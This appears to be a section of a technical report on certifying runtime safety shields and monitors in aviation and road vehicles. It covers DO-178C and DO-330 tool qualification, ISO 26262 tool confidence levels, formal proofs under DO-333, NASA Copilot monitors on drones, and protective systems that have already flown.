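### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

In 2011, the standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, which covers the tools that developers use. Both are still current. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The FAA's 2025 list of planned documents mentions a possible revision of the 2017 guidance, linked to a new document on commercial and open-source software.

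*Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* quotes the DO-330 rule that matters most for generated shields. Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard specifies. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that people can rely on it for a particular use.

How much evidence is needed depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Levels B to D are for progressively less serious failures. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

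| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software, and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a synthesis tool generates a Level A shield and nobody checks the shield, the developers have to qualify the tool to TQL-1, including its parser, optimiser and code generator. The correctness theorem helps with only part of that work. If they verify every generated shield with a model checker, they have to qualify the model checker instead of the synthesis tool, to TQL-5 or TQL-4.

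One check may not cover everything the standard requires of the output. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* lists objectives that include traceability, robustness and compatibility with the target computer. A model checker that confirms the three traffic-light rules does not address these objectives, so the developers also need reviews or tests.

Bloem and colleagues' suggestion to certify either the shield or the synthesis procedure therefore fits the aviation rules, under which the procedure can be certified through tool qualification.

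Checking tools can be hard to qualify too. The largest logic solvers contain 100,000 to 250,000 lines of optimised code, according to *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, and people still find bugs in mature ones. The paper calls the traditional qualification process infeasible for such solvers and recommends that they produce certificates which a much simpler program can check. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether developers could qualify a small certificate checker instead of a whole model checker. NASA has also published practice qualifications of two existing tools, the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk, to help applicants and authorities.

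Developers might also use two dissimilar tools in place of one qualified tool. DO-330 mentions this option, but Pothon recounts that a working group struggled to agree on a paper explaining it and withdrew the proposal. A shared parser or model would weaken the case for this option, because both tools could produce the same error.

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar rule. Under its 2018 edition, developers first decide whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely other steps are to prevent or catch it. The result is a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A shield generator with no dependable check after it would be at TCL3, but it could be at TCL1 if a later check were very likely to catch its errors.

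### Formal proofs as certification evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. Wagner and colleagues explain that developers no longer have to justify formal methods as an alternative to the standard's normal methods. The FAA still requires developers to set out in their certification plan how they will apply the supplement and which objectives their planned work will meet.

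DO-333 requires that the notation used in a proof have an exact mathematical meaning and that the method be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. Developers also have to state and justify every assumption, including those in the environment model. For the water tank, they would have to justify the assumption that no more than 2 litres flow in per second, perhaps with measurements of the pipe at the highest expected pressure.

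A proof about source code counts as evidence for the finished program only if the developers show that the proved properties still hold in the machine code. Developers who use CopilotVerifier but compile the flight version with more optimisation than the version it checked therefore need further evidence that the optimisation preserves those properties. They must also test the program on the target computer, because a proof about code cannot reveal a faulty memory chip.

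### The monitors on NASA Langley's drones

NASA's Copilot group had flown monitors for years as research, but had never argued to flight safety officials that a monitor reduced a hazard identified in a safety analysis. Then NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could help protect drones against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation from other aircraft.

Goodloe and colleagues write that the monitors would now count as critical flight software and need approval from NASA's safety officials. The monitors had to meet the criteria for Class C in NASA's software classification, while Copilot, which generates them, could stay in the less demanding Class D. DO-330 similarly allows a generator to meet a lower standard than its output if somebody checks the output.

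The group wrote the rules in Copilot with a team at NASA's Langley Research Center. The resulting application ran in the Core Flight System, a NASA framework in which software components exchange messages. It used messages from other components to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Scott and colleagues list three items of evidence that helped justify flying the monitors on the same vehicle.

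| Evidence | Source of the evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated C code matches the Copilot specification | Proof by CopilotVerifier | The monitor issues the warnings that the specification requires | Whether the specification describes the right dangers |
| The monitors use bounded time and memory | Randomised tests and tools that measure memory use | The monitor leaves enough time and memory for other flight software | A slow case that the tests never triggered |
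| The monitors do not crash or raise exceptions | Randomised tests | The monitor keeps running and does not disrupt the flight | A crash on inputs that the tests never tried |

The design of the code strengthens the second item. Copilot's generated C contains no loops or recursion, and each stream uses a fixed-size array, so time and memory use should be bounded. Tests can then show whether typical use fits the drone's computer. The proof also supports the third item, because by default it rules out undefined operations, a common cause of crashes, in the generated code. The functions that engineers write to handle the warnings still need tests or a separate analysis.

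All three items could be sound even if the rules were wrong. Copilot has other tools for checking the rules, including an interpreter that runs a specification before anyone connects it to a vehicle. In separate work on keeping aircraft apart, Goodloe describes proving that a separation rule gives the same answer when the relative position and velocity are both reversed, so whether a manoeuvre satisfies the rule doesn't depend on which of the two aircraft applies it. This proof is useful because a mistake in a sign or formula could easily break the symmetry.

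The evidence also has to make sense to reviewers. CopilotVerifier can print a plain description of each fact it proves, along with the formula it sent to the solver. Scott and colleagues show how to arrange these facts in a diagram that divides the claim that the code meets its requirements into smaller claims, such as that the starting values match. They are still working on making this convincing to auditors. Goodloe and colleagues say that the people who certify software need a lot of education about formal verification.

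Scott and colleagues report no faults in the monitors that flew. But these monitors only gave warnings, so a shield on the same drone would need more evidence. For example, the shield might block every switch to autopilot when there is no GPS signal. If the drone had also lost its radio link to the pilot, this could leave nobody in control. The developers would have to show that the drone had a safe alternative in every such case, and a winning region is meant to support that claim.

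### Protective systems that have flown

The US Air Force has fielded an automatic system on its F-16s that takes control from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example of F3269, with the pilot as the complex function. Nobody could verify every decision a pilot might make, so the safety argument has to depend on the protective system, as it does for a shield around a neural network.

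Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft whose controller includes a neural network. The network learns how the real aircraft differs from the model that engineers used to design the controller. A human safety pilot takes over if the aircraft behaves badly. Versions of this system had flown over a span of about two decades by 2021.

A human backup is flexible, but no one can prove that a person will respond correctly from every state. Reaction time also reduces the margin. If an aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and the pilot needs three seconds to take over, the aircraft travels 60 metres before the recovery begins. The trigger threshold has to allow for both that distance and the manoeuvre.

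Another of their examples is a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo drones. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the protective system ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. This backup is much simpler than one that must keep the drone flying, but it is safe only if the ground below is empty, so an outdated map could lead to an accident even if the system responds correctly. Because the drone flies over unpopulated areas, its assessed risk is low, and its development requirements can be less strict than an airliner's.

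Nagarajan and colleagues give no test results or fault counts for either the adaptive controller or the cargo drone. Their examples are evidence that the architecture is practical, but don't show how often such protection fails or which verification methods find the most faults.

### Checks from specification to hardware

A safety case for a shield needs evidence for every step from the original intention to the finished system's behaviour. Each method in this table can miss faults even when people apply it correctly.

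| Link | Method that checks it | Faults the method cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| From intention to specification | Expert review, specification reports, assertions and simulation | A danger that nobody thought of, such as a lorry still in the crossing |
| From the world to the environment model | Measurements, and checks of the model while the system runs | Conditions absent from the measurements, or a change that leaves no time to respond |
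| From specification and model to the finished design | Model checking, or an invariant check of the finished circuit | Wrong rules, a wrong model, or a property that nobody specified |
| From design to source code | Translation validation, or a generator with a correctness proof | Errors already in the design, and missed deadlines |
| From source code to machine code | A verified compiler, or translation validation of the compiled program | Errors already in the source code, and processor behaviour missing from the formal model |
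| From machine code to running time and memory use | Measurement on the target computer | A slow or memory-hungry case that the tests never triggered |
| From the computer to sensors, wires and actuators | Combinatorial tests of the assembled hardware | Faults that need more factors than the tests combine, and damage after the tests |
| From the shield to the whole system | Simulation and trials, including with an adversarial controller | Rare events that never occurred, and errors in the simulator |
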